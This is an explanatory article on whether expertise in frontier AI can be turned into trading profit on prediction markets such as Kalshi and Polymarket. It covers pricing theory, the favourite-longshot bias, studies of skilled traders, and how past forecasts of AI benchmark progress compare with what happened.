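# Can technical knowledge of frontier AI models be turned into profit on prediction markets?

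## What do people buy and sell when they bet on AI capabilities?

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts tied to future events, such as an election, an interest-rate decision or the release of an AI model. The theory dates to 1945, when the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that prices pool knowledge scattered among many people better than a central planner could. The Iowa Electronic Markets have offered contracts on US elections since 1988, but large public markets are much newer. In January 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on forecasting, reported that monthly trading had risen from millions of dollars to billions. Sport made up 81% of trading on Kalshi and 37% on Polymarket, the two big exchanges.

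AI is a small part of prediction market trading. People bet on which company will have the top-ranked model at the end of a month, when a new model will come out, and whether an AI system will pass some test by a deadline. The prices amount to public forecasts of AI progress, backed by money. If those forecasts are poor, someone who understands frontier models (the most capable AI models of the day) should be able to forecast better and profit from the difference. Whether that works depends a good deal on exactly what is being traded.

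### How a contract gets its price

People buy and sell event contracts, which pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Every contract has resolution criteria, the written rules and named source that determine whether it pays. On Kalshi, a buyer takes either the Yes or the No side, at a price between 1 and 99 cents.

Traders set that price, not the exchange. Suppose one person offers 60 cents for Yes in a new market and another offers 40 cents for No. The offers add up to $1, so Polymarket matches them and uses the dollar to create one Yes share and one No share, which go to their buyers. Whoever is right collects the whole dollar. Either person can also sell their share to another trader before the outcome is known.

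From then on, the price depends on the order book, the list of offers that nobody has accepted yet. In the example in Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, buyers bid up to 71 cents for Yes and sellers ask at least 74, a 3-cent gap called the spread. Only 5,010 contracts are on sale at 74 cents, so a person who wants 10,000 must pay more for the rest. The amount that traders can buy or sell near the best prices is called the market's depth. An offer to buy Yes at 71 cents is also an offer to sell No at 29, so the same book covers both sides.

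The percentage Polymarket displays is usually the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask. If the best bid is 34 cents and the best ask is 40, the site shows 37%, but someone who wants to trade immediately has to buy at 40 or sell at 34. When the spread is wider than 10 cents, the site shows the price of the last trade instead, which may be old if the contract is rarely traded.

### Why people read the price as a probability

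The usual argument is that a contract with a 40% chance of paying $1 is worth 40 cents on average, according to Kalshi's *Working with Event Contracts*. If many traders think the chance is higher than the price implies, they buy, which pushes the price up until it matches what they believe.

*Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2004) showed that the price need not match the traders' average belief. In its model, traders care only about expected winnings, so each spends a whole budget on whichever side looks underpriced. At a price of 75 cents, a dollar buys one and a third Yes contracts or four No contracts. Every Yes needs a matching No, so the market balances only when traders spend three dollars on Yes for every dollar on No. If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, a price of 75 cents therefore means that 75% of traders put the chance above 75%, but it doesn't show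 how far above or how far below the others are. If the 75% are only just above that price and the rest think the event is impossible, the average belief is about 56%. If the 75% are certain and the rest are only just below the price, the average is about 94%. In general, for a price *p* in dollars, the average belief lies between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*², a range that is widest at 50 cents and narrow near zero and one dollar.

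Manski's result depends heavily on his assumption that traders are reckless. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) assumed some caution instead. If traders value money logarithmically (each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them), each trader's stake grows in proportion to the gap between their belief and the price, and the price exactly equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. Under other common attitudes to risk, the price typically differed from the average belief by less than a percentage point when beliefs spanned ten points. The difference was larger when traders disagreed more widely and when the price was close to zero or $1.

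To profit, a trader needs to know whether events happen as often as prices imply, not what the average belief is. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) seems right to call Manski's paper something of a red herring, because defenders of these markets claim that the price predicts well, not that it equals the mean opinion. Beliefs are still weighted by money, as in the theory, so an expert with $500 hardly moves a price that people with $50,000 have set.

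### Where people trade

Kalshi and Polymarket take real-money bets. Kalshi operates in the United States under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal derivatives regulator. It has listed contracts on AI models since 2023, according to PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* (2025). Polymarket runs on cryptocurrency. In August 2025 it was still offshore and closed to Americans, but it has since opened a US exchange. Prices on the two sites sometimes differ. On 28 August 2025, Kalshi's traders gave Google's Gemini a 58% chance of being the best AI at the end of the year, while Polymarket's traders gave Google 66%.

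Manifold works in much the same way but with play money, and its users write their own questions. Metaculus has no trading. Its users enter probabilities, which the site scores once the outcome is known. Many capability forecasts (probabilities that AI systems will reach a stated level by a stated date) come from Metaculus, so even when one proves badly wrong, nobody could have bet against it there.

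Dan Schwarz, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus who now runs the forecasting company FutureSearch, tried to compare the accuracy of real-money prices with that of forecasts on sites that don't use real money for the magazine Asterisk (2026). He couldn't, because too few questions appeared on both kinds of site.

### Four kinds of AI contract

The most heavily traded contracts are bets on which company or model ranks first. Polymarket's contract for November 2026 was titled "Which company has the best AI model end of November?" DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) reported that traders gave Google a 97.25% chance on 24 November. "Best" here means first on the Arena leaderboard, a public ranking based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Kalshi's contracts are on individual models rather than companies, so a trader who correctly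 predicts that Google will rank first can still lose by picking the wrong Gemini model.

Other contracts are bets on release dates. People traded $369,000 on Polymarket's "GPT-5.6 released by June 15, 2026?", according to Struct, a site that displays the exchange's records. Kalshi had a market on when Google would release Gemini 3.5 Pro, and SailGP's *Best AI Prediction Market Sites of 2026* (2026) listed the "before August 1st" contract at 50 cents for Yes and 56 cents for No. Spreads can be wide enough that buying both sides of this contract would have cost $1.06 for a certain $1.

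Benchmark contracts pay out based on a test score. One on Polymarket pays if an AI model scores at least 90% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The main source for the result is the research group Epoch AI. Struct's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?* showed 189 traders and about $58,000 in trading volume. The same question for 2025 had 365 traders and $191,000 in volume.

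Other contracts are on milestones, achievements that people outside the field would recognise. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading maths contest for school students, and had drawn $88,019. Polymarket's contract on a 2025 gold medal had about $1 million of volume and 929 traders, according to Struct.

The medal contracts also show that a contract's rules can differ from the event in its title. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced models that had solved five of the six olympiad problems, just enough for gold, as Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) noted. Yet Yes sold for a tenth of a cent in the last trades that Struct lists for the Polymarket contract. Its rules required either the IMO Grand Challenge or the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad to show that an AI had won its challenge or prize.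 Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* required only a gold-medal score, achieved under the human time limits and reported by reliable publications within a month of the contest. Someone who foresaw the July result, bought Yes on Polymarket and held on would have been right about AI, on the plain meaning of the question, but left with almost worthless contracts.

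### How much money is involved

Published figures for the size of these markets vary widely, mostly because they count different things. Raab (2025), in *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses*, put trading at around $20 million for August 2025, before the month had ended. That figure covered all AI contracts, including those on whether AI regulation would become federal law and whether OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would get a stake in the company. Schwarz, in Asterisk, gives $25 million for contracts on which lab would have the top model. He started with every Kalshi and Polymarket market from January 2024 to 8 March 2026, about 194,000 in total, and cut them to 13,500 by removing whole categories he judged useless.

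His $25 million cannot be the full total for those two years. DeFi Rate compiled the exchanges' own data on the monthly best-model contracts, and Polymarket's figure for December 2025 alone was higher.

| Best-model contracts for | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $7.5 million | $0.29 million |
| December 2025 | $36.3 million | $0.47 million |
| February 2026 | $22.5 million | $3.23 million |
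| June 2026 | $22.3 million | $0.06 million |
| October 2026 | $4.2 million | $0.10 million |

The two exchanges' combined total for November 2026 had reached about $1.95 million by the 24th. So this part of the market has shrunk a great deal since the winter of 2025, even as AI has become bigger news.

These sums are trading volume, which counts a contract again each time somebody resells it, so they don't show how much a skilled trader could have won. The Kalshi column also counts each contract at its $1 face value, so a thousand contracts bought at 2 cents each add $1,000 to the total, although the buyer paid only $20.

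### Edge, calibration and the Brier score

A trader's edge is the difference between the trader's probability and the market price, when the trader's probability is the more accurate. Take a contract that costs 40 cents and has a true chance of 55%. The buyer gains 60 cents with probability 0.55 and loses 40 cents with probability 0.45:

0.55 × 60 − 0.45 × 40 = 33 − 18 = 15 cents

If someone pays 40 cents for a contract that has a 55% chance of paying $1, they make an average profit of 15 cents before costs. If the true chance is 35%, then however sure the buyer felt, the same purchase loses an average of 5 cents.

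Luck can outweigh an edge of this size over a small number of bets, so a short winning streak is weak evidence of skill. After ten separate bets like the one above, a trader with the 15-cent edge has about a 10% chance of having lost money overall. A trader with no edge, who pays 40 cents for contracts that pay out 40% of the time, has about a 37% chance of having made money.

Judging the prices also takes many contracts. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If prices are well calibrated, about 70 in 100 of the contracts that trade at 70 cents should pay. Prices keep moving until the end, so anyone measuring calibration has to choose when to record them. Schwarz used prices from 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it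 does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

An expert can profit even in a well-calibrated market by judging which contracts are more likely to pay. If ten contracts all trade at 50 cents and five pay, the market is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Suppose an expert gives five of them an 80% chance of paying and the other five a 20% chance, and four of the first group and one of the second pay. The expert is also perfectly calibrated, but has a better Brier score of 0.16. Buying Yes on the first five and No on the rest costs $5 and returns $8.

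### The claim, and what people mistake for it

The claim that technical knowledge is profitable on these markets has two parts. The first is that AI contracts are systematically mispriced, meaning that prices are wrong in the same direction across many contracts, so a trading rule stated in advance would have made money. The second is that a person who understands frontier models can spot those errors and profit from them.

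Much of the evidence offered that technical knowledge of AI can be turned into profit supports a weaker claim. Forecasters may well have misjudged AI, but a survey answer or a Metaculus forecast is not a price, and the market may have been more accurate on the same day. Showing that market prices were wrong requires a record of prices compared with outcomes under the contracts' own rules, and the olympiad case shows that those outcomes can differ from what AI systems actually did. Even if prices were wrong, a trader could have made money only if a profit remained after the spread and fees, given the small amounts on offer.

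Individual winners are weaker evidence than they seem that technical knowledge is profitable. Foster McCoy, a 27-year-old day trader whom Raab interviewed, made $10,000 in a few hours in August 2025. He noticed that others were misreading a ranking site that appeared to favour OpenAI's new GPT-5, bet $4,500 on Gemini, and sold as other traders realised their mistake. He had made $170,000 on Kalshi since the start of that year from $3.2 million of trades, or about 5 cents on each dollar traded. That record is harder to attribute to luck than a single win. But the August trade took attention and speed and, as far as the story shows, no special understanding of how the models work.

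## Why would a wrong price last, and who gains from it?

When Foster McCoy bought Gemini contracts in August 2025, other people sold them to him for less than they were soon worth. Before fees, a prediction market only moves money between its users, so each profit is somebody else's loss. A trader can therefore profit from AI contracts only if other people keep trading at bad prices and better-informed traders haven't already taken their money. Economists have argued for decades about why either would happen, mostly in the stock market.

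### The case against any edge

The efficient-markets hypothesis holds that prices already reflect what the public knows. Suppose a lab publishes a test score that makes its next model look like the clear leader, and the news justifies a rise in the contract on that lab from 40 cents to 60. The first few readers can buy at 40, but someone who reads the same page an hour later will find the price already at 60. So a trader can profit from public facts only by getting to them sooner, or understanding them better, than the people who set the price.

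There is decent evidence that prediction market prices are hard to beat. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, which found the forecasts well calibrated overall. But calibration is a fairly weak test, as Decker argues in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (2026). Trying to beat the price directly is a harder one. *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) cites an attempt by Young to predict whether bitcoin would rise or fall over 15 minutes. Young's model used 43 measures of trading activity, did slightly worse than Polymarket's price, and lost a little money in simulated trading. Bitcoin is an especially hard market to beat, though, because professionals with fast computers trade it all day. Far fewer of them trade on the release date of the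 next Gemini.

In 1982, Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved what is now known as the no-trade theorem. It implies that people who know something others don't may find nobody to trade with. Suppose Ann and Bob both start at 50% for some event. Ann then learns something that raises her estimate to 70%, and offers Bob 55 cents for a Yes contract. Bob doesn't know what she has learned, but he knows she would offer 55 cents only if her information put the chance above 55%. He should expect to lose if he sells, so he refuses. Raising the offer to 65 cents doesn't help, because Bob can apply the same reasoning to any price Ann is willing to pay.

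The proof relies on strong assumptions. Traders must start from the same beliefs, so they would agree if they had the same information. They must all be rational and know this about each other. The new information must also be their only reason to trade, so nobody trades for enjoyment or to insure against a loss. Under these conditions, private information can move the price but can't cause a trade.

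People trade billions of dollars a month on these exchanges, so at least one assumption fails, and probably all do. Some people bet for fun or out of loyalty to a company. Others hold firm opinions and never ask why a stranger is keen to take the other side. The theorem is still useful to traders because it suggests asking, before every purchase, why the other person is selling. An AI researcher who has no answer may be in Bob's position.

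### Why some errors have to remain

In 1980 Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed that prices can't be perfectly efficient if information takes money or effort to gather. If prices already reflected everything worth knowing, nobody would have a financial reason to read technical reports. But then prices would no longer reflect what was in the reports, and reading them would become profitable again. The market settles in between, with errors just large enough to compensate informed traders for their work. Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, reaches the same conclusion for prediction markets, where some mispricing has to persist and informed traders earn money in proportion to their advantage.

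In this argument, profit compensates traders for their research. Someone who spends ten hours a week following frontier models, and values that time at $100 an hour, has to make $52,000 a year from trading to break even. Someone who already does this reading for work has almost no extra cost, and can profit from pricing errors too small to interest a full-time specialist. This seems to be the best theoretical reason to expect AI practitioners to have an advantage. But there are many thousands of them, and each one who trades leaves smaller errors for the rest.

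Albert Kyle worked out in 1985 how much an informed trader can make. In the simplest version of his model, one trader knows a contract's correct value, *v*, while the price starts at *p*₀. Other people trade for reasons unrelated to *v*, and their purchases minus their sales come to some random number, *u*. A market maker (someone who stands ready to buy or sell) sees only the total order, *x* + *u*, where *x* is the informed trader's part. Since a large total might mean that somebody knows something, the market maker raises the price in proportion to it:

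*p* = *p*₀ + λ(*x* + *u*)

The informed trader expects to make *x*(*v* − *p*₀ − λ*x*), which is greatest when *x* = (*v* − *p*₀)/2λ. An order of that size moves the price halfway to its correct value. Buying more would raise the price of all the other contracts, which would cost the trader more than the extra contracts would earn. The market maker expects this and chooses λ to break even on average, which gives λ = σ*v*/2σ*u*, where σ*v* is the typical size of the initial error in the price and σ*u* is the typical size of the uninformed order (both are standard deviations). The informed trader's expected profit is σ*v*σ*u*/2.

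Suppose the price is typically wrong by 20 cents and the uninformed order is typically 1,000 contracts. Every 100 contracts then move the price by a cent. If a contract is 20 cents too cheap, the informed trader buys 1,000 of them, pays about 10 cents above the starting price, and expects to make the other 10 cents on each, or $100 in all. If the uninformed order were typically 10,000 contracts, the same knowledge would be worth $1,000.

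What a trader can earn depends as much on how many uninformed people are trading as on what the trader knows. This hurts traders who specialise in AI rankings. If uninformed orders on Polymarket's best-model contracts shrank in proportion to total trading, a trader would have earned only about 12% as much from an insight about the October 2026 contract as from an equally good one about the December 2025 contract.

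Kyle's trader is also the only one who knows the correct value. If ten traders know it and each allows for what the others will do, each one's expected profit falls from σ*v*σ*u*/2 to about 3% of σ*v*σ*u*. In the example with 1,000 uninformed contracts, each makes less than $6, and all ten together make about $58. An insight that every competent machine-learning engineer shares is therefore worth very little to any of them, even if the general public has missed it.

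#### The danger of trading with someone who knows more

Makers, who post offers and wait, risk losing money to people who know more than they do. This is called adverse selection, and Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom showed in 1985 that it creates a spread even if posting offers costs nothing. Suppose the public gives an event a 50% chance, one trader in ten knows the result, and the other nine buy or sell at random. If the answer is Yes, 55% of the orders that arrive are purchases, because the informed 10% all buy and so do half of the other 90%. If the answer is No, only 45% of the orders are purchases. A purchase therefore raises the chance of Yes from 50% to 55%, and a maker who sells below 55 cents loses money on average. By the same reasoning, a maker who pays more than 45 cents also loses money on average, so the spread has to be at least 10 cents.

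An AI expert who posts offers on release dates risks trading against lab employees who may know more. Nechepurenko lists several OpenAI product launches among the episodes of suspected informed trading on Polymarket. Even without insiders, the other traders may be better informed than average. In *Polymarket-v1 Database*, Qin and Yang (2026) found smaller forecast errors in markets with wider spreads, and they suggest that niche markets attract specialists while casual bettors go elsewhere. Their explanation is a guess, but it fits AI contracts well enough that an expert shouldn't assume the other traders are uninformed.

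#### Why professionals don't correct every error

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1997 that professional investors with plenty of capital still leave some pricing errors uncorrected because they mostly invest other people's money. If a fund bets against a wrong price and the error grows, the fund shows a loss. Its clients then withdraw their money, and the fund has to sell just when the opportunity is best.

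This trap is less of a problem on a prediction market, where a buyer pays in full at the start and can simply wait for the contract to settle. But the buyer's money is tied up until then. A contract worth 97 cents that sells for 95 a year before it settles returns about 2%, and a savings account might pay more. Unless the exchange pays interest on the stake, traders have little reason to buy, and the price can stay 2 cents too low for months. Long-dated AI contracts, such as those on what models will be able to do by the end of next year, are the obvious place to look for these errors, but the long wait also makes the errors worth least there.

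### Cheap contracts and impatient buyers

The best-documented error in betting prices is the favourite–longshot bias, in which unlikely outcomes cost too much and likely ones too little. Gamblers on horse races have long lost more per dollar on outsiders than on favourites.

*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found that low-priced contracts on Kalshi were overpriced. The study used 313,972 prices for 46,282 contracts, from the exchange's opening in 2021 to April 2025. People who bought at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. An error of a few cents has a larger percentage effect on low-priced contracts. A 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time loses 40% of the stake on average, while a 95-cent contract that wins 98% of the time gains only about 3%.

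Makers, who post offers, lost 9.64% on the average contract, while takers, who accept those offers, lost 31.46%. These averages overstate the loss per dollar, because they count a 3-cent contract as heavily as a 90-cent one, and a third of the prices were at 10 cents or below. Makers who paid 50 cents or more earned 2.6%.

Some of the difference between makers' and takers' returns comes from the bid-ask spread and fees. In one inflation market that Bürgi and colleagues describe, a taker could buy Yes at 32 cents, while the best standing bid was 28. A maker could have bid 30 and waited. If the true chance was 30%, the maker would break even on average if the bid was filled. The taker would overpay by 2 cents and also owe a fee of about 1.5 cents (at the time, 7% of *P*(1 − *P*) for a price of *P* dollars), for an average loss of roughly 10%, even though the price was close to the true chance.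 Kalshi didn't charge makers until after April 2025, so the 2.6% return is probably higher than a maker could expect now.

The rest seems to come from who chooses to wait. In the model that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to the data, people with the most extreme opinions accept whatever price is on offer because they think it is a bargain. People with milder opinions, the makers, post those offers and wait. Disagreement alone doesn't reproduce the results, because without any bias in beliefs, makers in the model earn most on cheap contracts, when in reality they lost money on them. The model fits only if people also slightly overrate small chances, treating a 5% chance as about 9% on average.

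On Polymarket the pattern is weaker and depends on the method of counting. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analyzes 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19% of the money spent on them, though the margin of error includes a small profit. The same purchases gained 4% when related contracts were grouped by event and each event was counted once. Purchases at 90 cents or more made money under every method, but always less than 1%. In Polymarket's technology category, which covers more than AI, the average contract bought below 10 cents lost about 21%, and the average contract bought at 90 cents or more gained 0.8%.

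A trader could act on this bias without any technical knowledge of AI. If someone buys No on every dramatic AI prediction and makes a little money, that may show that the Yes contracts are overpriced, but it isn't evidence about the value of technical knowledge. The bias also hurts experts who buy cheap Yes contracts on breakthroughs they think the public underrates. They may be right about AI progress in general and still lose money, because other enthusiasts have already pushed up the price.

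#### Why the bias has lasted

Bürgi and colleagues suggest that Kalshi's markets were too small to attract professionals. Half of the contracts drew less than about $9,000 each in total, and even the busiest tenth averaged only $526,245. The returns were also very risky, with a standard deviation of 33% around that average profit of 2.6%. People may also not have known about the bias. If so, publishing it should help remove it, as has happened with many stock market anomalies. The bias they measured in early 2025 was less than half as strong as in 2024, although the 2025 estimate is imprecise.

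Posting offers isn't a reliable way to make money either. InGame, reporting on a study of Polymarket by Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, says that someone who only posts offers is nearly 36 percentage points less likely to lose money than someone who only accepts them. But Qin and Yang found that 1% of the accounts that post offers handle 84% of the money traded that way, and an operation of that size can presumably withdraw its offers within moments of any news. An AI researcher who posts a bid before going to bed can't do that while asleep, and may wake up to find that somebody accepted the bid because a lab had announced a delay.

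### How many traders are skilled

The theory allows some people to win consistently. Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung tried to count them in *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?* (2026). They analysed every Polymarket trade from 2023 to 2025, covering 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trading (Tradebytes, 2026). They judged only accounts with at least ten trades (LeCompte, *Wisdom of a Few?*).

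Total profit is a poor guide to skill, since one large lucky bet can outweigh a hundred bad ones. The researchers instead compared each account's profit with what it would have made by trading at random. They took the account's actual trades and randomly reversed the direction of some, so that a purchase might become a sale. *Polymarket's "smart money" is just 3% of users, study finds* reports that they repeated this 10,000 times. An account counted as skilled if its real profit was higher than nearly all of the random ones. The method is fair to people who trade very different things, because each account is compared only with random versions of its own trades.

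Only 3.14% of accounts, or around 54,000, passed. Another 0.1% were market makers, who earn money by posting offers on a large scale. Together the two groups took more than 30% of all profits. ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket* reports that 67% of accounts lost money. That leaves about 30% that made money without clearly beating chance, so only about one winning account in ten showed skill. The lists of the biggest earners and the skilled traders overlapped by just 12%, which is a good reason to ignore stories about people who made a fortune on one contract.

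With so many accounts, any test of skill will pass some traders who were merely lucky. A test that passed only the luckiest 1% of unskilled traders would still pass about 17,000 out of 1.72 million. Later trades that weren't used to pick the skilled group are more convincing evidence. On those trades, 44% of the skilled accounts qualified again, when luck alone would have produced a figure close to 3%. Of the winners who hadn't passed the test, 60% went on to lose money. The 56% of skilled accounts that didn't qualify again may still have been skilled, since a shorter record makes the test harder to pass.

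Akey and colleagues are more doubtful about skill. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, they found that 1% of the profitable users took 76.5% of the profits, but that doing well in one month only modestly predicted doing well in the next. They warn that even this may reflect sample selection. For example, people who lose tend to stop trading, so those who remain are an unusual group. A single month is also a noisy measure of ability, and the 44% figure seems too far above 3% for selection to explain all of it. Probably some people can beat these markets repeatedly, but far fewer than have made a profit.

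Gómez-Cram and colleagues also flagged 1,950 accounts for suspected inside knowledge. Tradebytes reports that, per dollar traded, these accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much as skilled traders did. According to The Jerusalem Post, skilled traders tend to react first to news, and the direction of their trades predicts both the next price change and the final outcome. An AI expert who is neither an insider nor especially quick will often trade after both groups.

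The losses that fund informed traders' profits come from large bettors as well as small ones. Klement's *A fundamental flaw of prediction markets* describes a Berkeley study of 5,456 markets on bitcoin prices, basketball games and the words executives would use on earnings calls. The largest trades had the smallest edge, and on basketball and earnings calls they lost money on average. In Kyle's terms, the ideal counterparty for an informed trader is a rich, confident person with no special knowledge. The study didn't cover AI markets, so it is unclear whether AI contracts attract such people.

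The 3.14% figure also covers every subject on Polymarket. In Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data, which span roughly the same period, technology accounts for 1.1% of the money spent. The skilled group could contain hundreds of AI specialists or almost none, and an engineer couldn't infer much about their own prospects from a political trader's success.

### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

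A person who trades only AI contracts will find it hard to tell from their own results whether they have an edge. Suppose they pay 50 cents each for contracts that have a 55% chance of paying $1, which gives them an edge of 5 cents per contract. Each bet wins or loses 50 cents, so the standard deviation of a single result is about 50 cents, ten times the edge. Over *n* independent bets, the standard deviation of the average result shrinks to about 50/√*n* cents.

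Statisticians usually want a test that wrongly finds an edge in only 5% of cases when there is none, and that finds a real one 80% of the time. To meet both standards, the edge has to be 2.8 times the standard deviation of the average (1.96 for the first standard plus 0.84 for the second). So:

5 = 2.8 × 50/√*n*, which gives √*n* = 28 and *n* = 784

The number falls quickly as the edge grows, because it depends on the square of the edge.

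| Edge on a 50-cent contract | Independent bets needed | Years at 50 bets a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4,900 | 98 |
| 5 points | 784 | 16 |
| 10 points | 196 | 4 |
| 15 points | 87 | just under 2 |

A trader may not find fifty independent bets on AI each year. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe counted 1,016 technology events with any trading on Polymarket between November 2022 and March 2026, including some that had nothing to do with AI. To make 784 bets, a trader would have needed a 5-point edge in more than three-quarters of these events.

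Many AI contracts also depend on the same facts. A delay to a Google model can decide the contract on that model's release date, the contracts on which company leads at the end of that month and the next, and perhaps one on a test score. Ten bets with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair carry about as much information as two independent ones (10 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 1.8). Someone who made 60 bets in a year, all around six big launches, has closer to 11 independent results than 60. By the time anyone has collected 784 results, the labs, the models and the other traders will all have changed, so an edge the test confirms may no longer exist.

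Public success stories are even harder to judge, because people who fail rarely publicize it. If 1,000 people with no edge each made 784 bets, about 25 of them would do well enough by luck to pass the test, and those 25 would be the most likely to write about their methods.

A trader in AI contracts can get an answer sooner in two ways. The first is to write down a probability for every AI contract, including those not worth trading, and compare the Brier score of these forecasts with that of the market prices at the same moments. This provides more data without risking money, although linked outcomes are still a problem. The second is to track the price after each purchase. Prices move by much less than the 50 cents that a settled bet wins or loses, so there is less noise. If the price rises by an average of 2 cents in the week after a purchase, with a standard deviation of 10 cents, 196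 independent purchases are enough to detect the rise. Such a record shows that the trader can anticipate other traders, which is all that matters to someone who sells early, as McCoy did. It is weaker evidence for someone who plans to hold until the contract settles, because other traders may be moving towards the same mistake.

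## How well has AI progress been forecast, and do technical experts forecast it better?

It may take years to tell from one person's trades on AI whether they have skill, but researchers have been collecting and scoring forecasts of AI progress since 2021. These forecasts show whether people tend to underestimate AI progress and whether experts are more accurate than everyone else. Because they come from surveys and tournaments, not markets, they can't show that anyone missed a chance to profit.

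### Early forecasts were far too low

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a crowd forecasting site, of how well AI models would score on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. The two most notable were MATH, a set of maths contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The forecasters expected the best MATH score in mid-2022 to be 12.7%. Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. Progress on MMLU was also at the far upper end of what they had thought possible. Steinhardt's impression was that AI experts, himself included, had underestimated progress too.

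In July 2022 he published his own forecasts of the best MATH and MMLU scores as of the end of June 2023. Those scores turned out to be 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. He had given a 41% chance to a lower MATH score and a 66% chance to a lower MMLU score, so he was a little too optimistic about MATH and too cautious about MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH, but the MMLU result was far outside their predicted range, even though their forecasts closed a month after his.

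Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, AI experts next, then superforecasters (people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were very accurate), and Hypermind last. The ranking of the experts and superforecasters is uncertain because they had taken part in a separate tournament that asked about 2024, so he could judge them only by how plausible their forecasts looked a year later.

He had spotted one of Hypermind's errors in advance. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, but he had worked out that a model combining the strengths of two published models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would already score about 74.2%. A forecaster would need to have read and understood both papers to notice that. However, the Metaculus crowd, which anyone could join, finished just ahead of him, and two benchmarks are too few to tell which was the better forecaster.

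### Experts against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to forecast better, ran the separate tournament, called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included superforecasters and experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biology. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems later did.

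| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold-medal result at the maths olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The three benchmark figures appear to give the chance of a score at least as high as the real one. If so, they are less bad than they look, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average only 50%, with half of all results above the middle of the forecast. The experts' figures of 21%, 25% and 44% are on the low side but not very surprising. The superforecasters' figures are surprising, because if the benchmarks were unrelated, all three results would land in the top fifth of a calibrated forecaster's predicted range less than once in a hundred times. But better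 language models raise scores on all three benchmarks, so the evidence is weaker than those odds suggest.

The olympiad question is simpler because it has a yes-or-no answer. Both groups thought a gold medal by 2025 was very unlikely. The experts gave it nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but their Brier score was hardly better, at 0.84 against 0.95.

Across all 38 questions, however, the experts had no advantage. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be chance. Most of the questions were not about AI, and in climate technology the experts did worse. For 2024, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air and superforecasters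 expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

In both fields, the specialists expected more from their own technology than the superforecasters did. AI then advanced quickly, while climate technology advanced slowly. The AI experts may have understood something that generalists missed, or they may have had the usual enthusiasm for their own subject and been lucky. Four related outcomes aren't enough to tell which.

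Individual forecasters in the tournament, expert or not, also failed to beat two very simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. The no-change rule would have predicted MATH scores very badly.

### Forecasts for 2025 came closer

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the publisher AI Digest about where AI would stand at the end of the year. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with the results.

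| Question | Latest figure at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard maths | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
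| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

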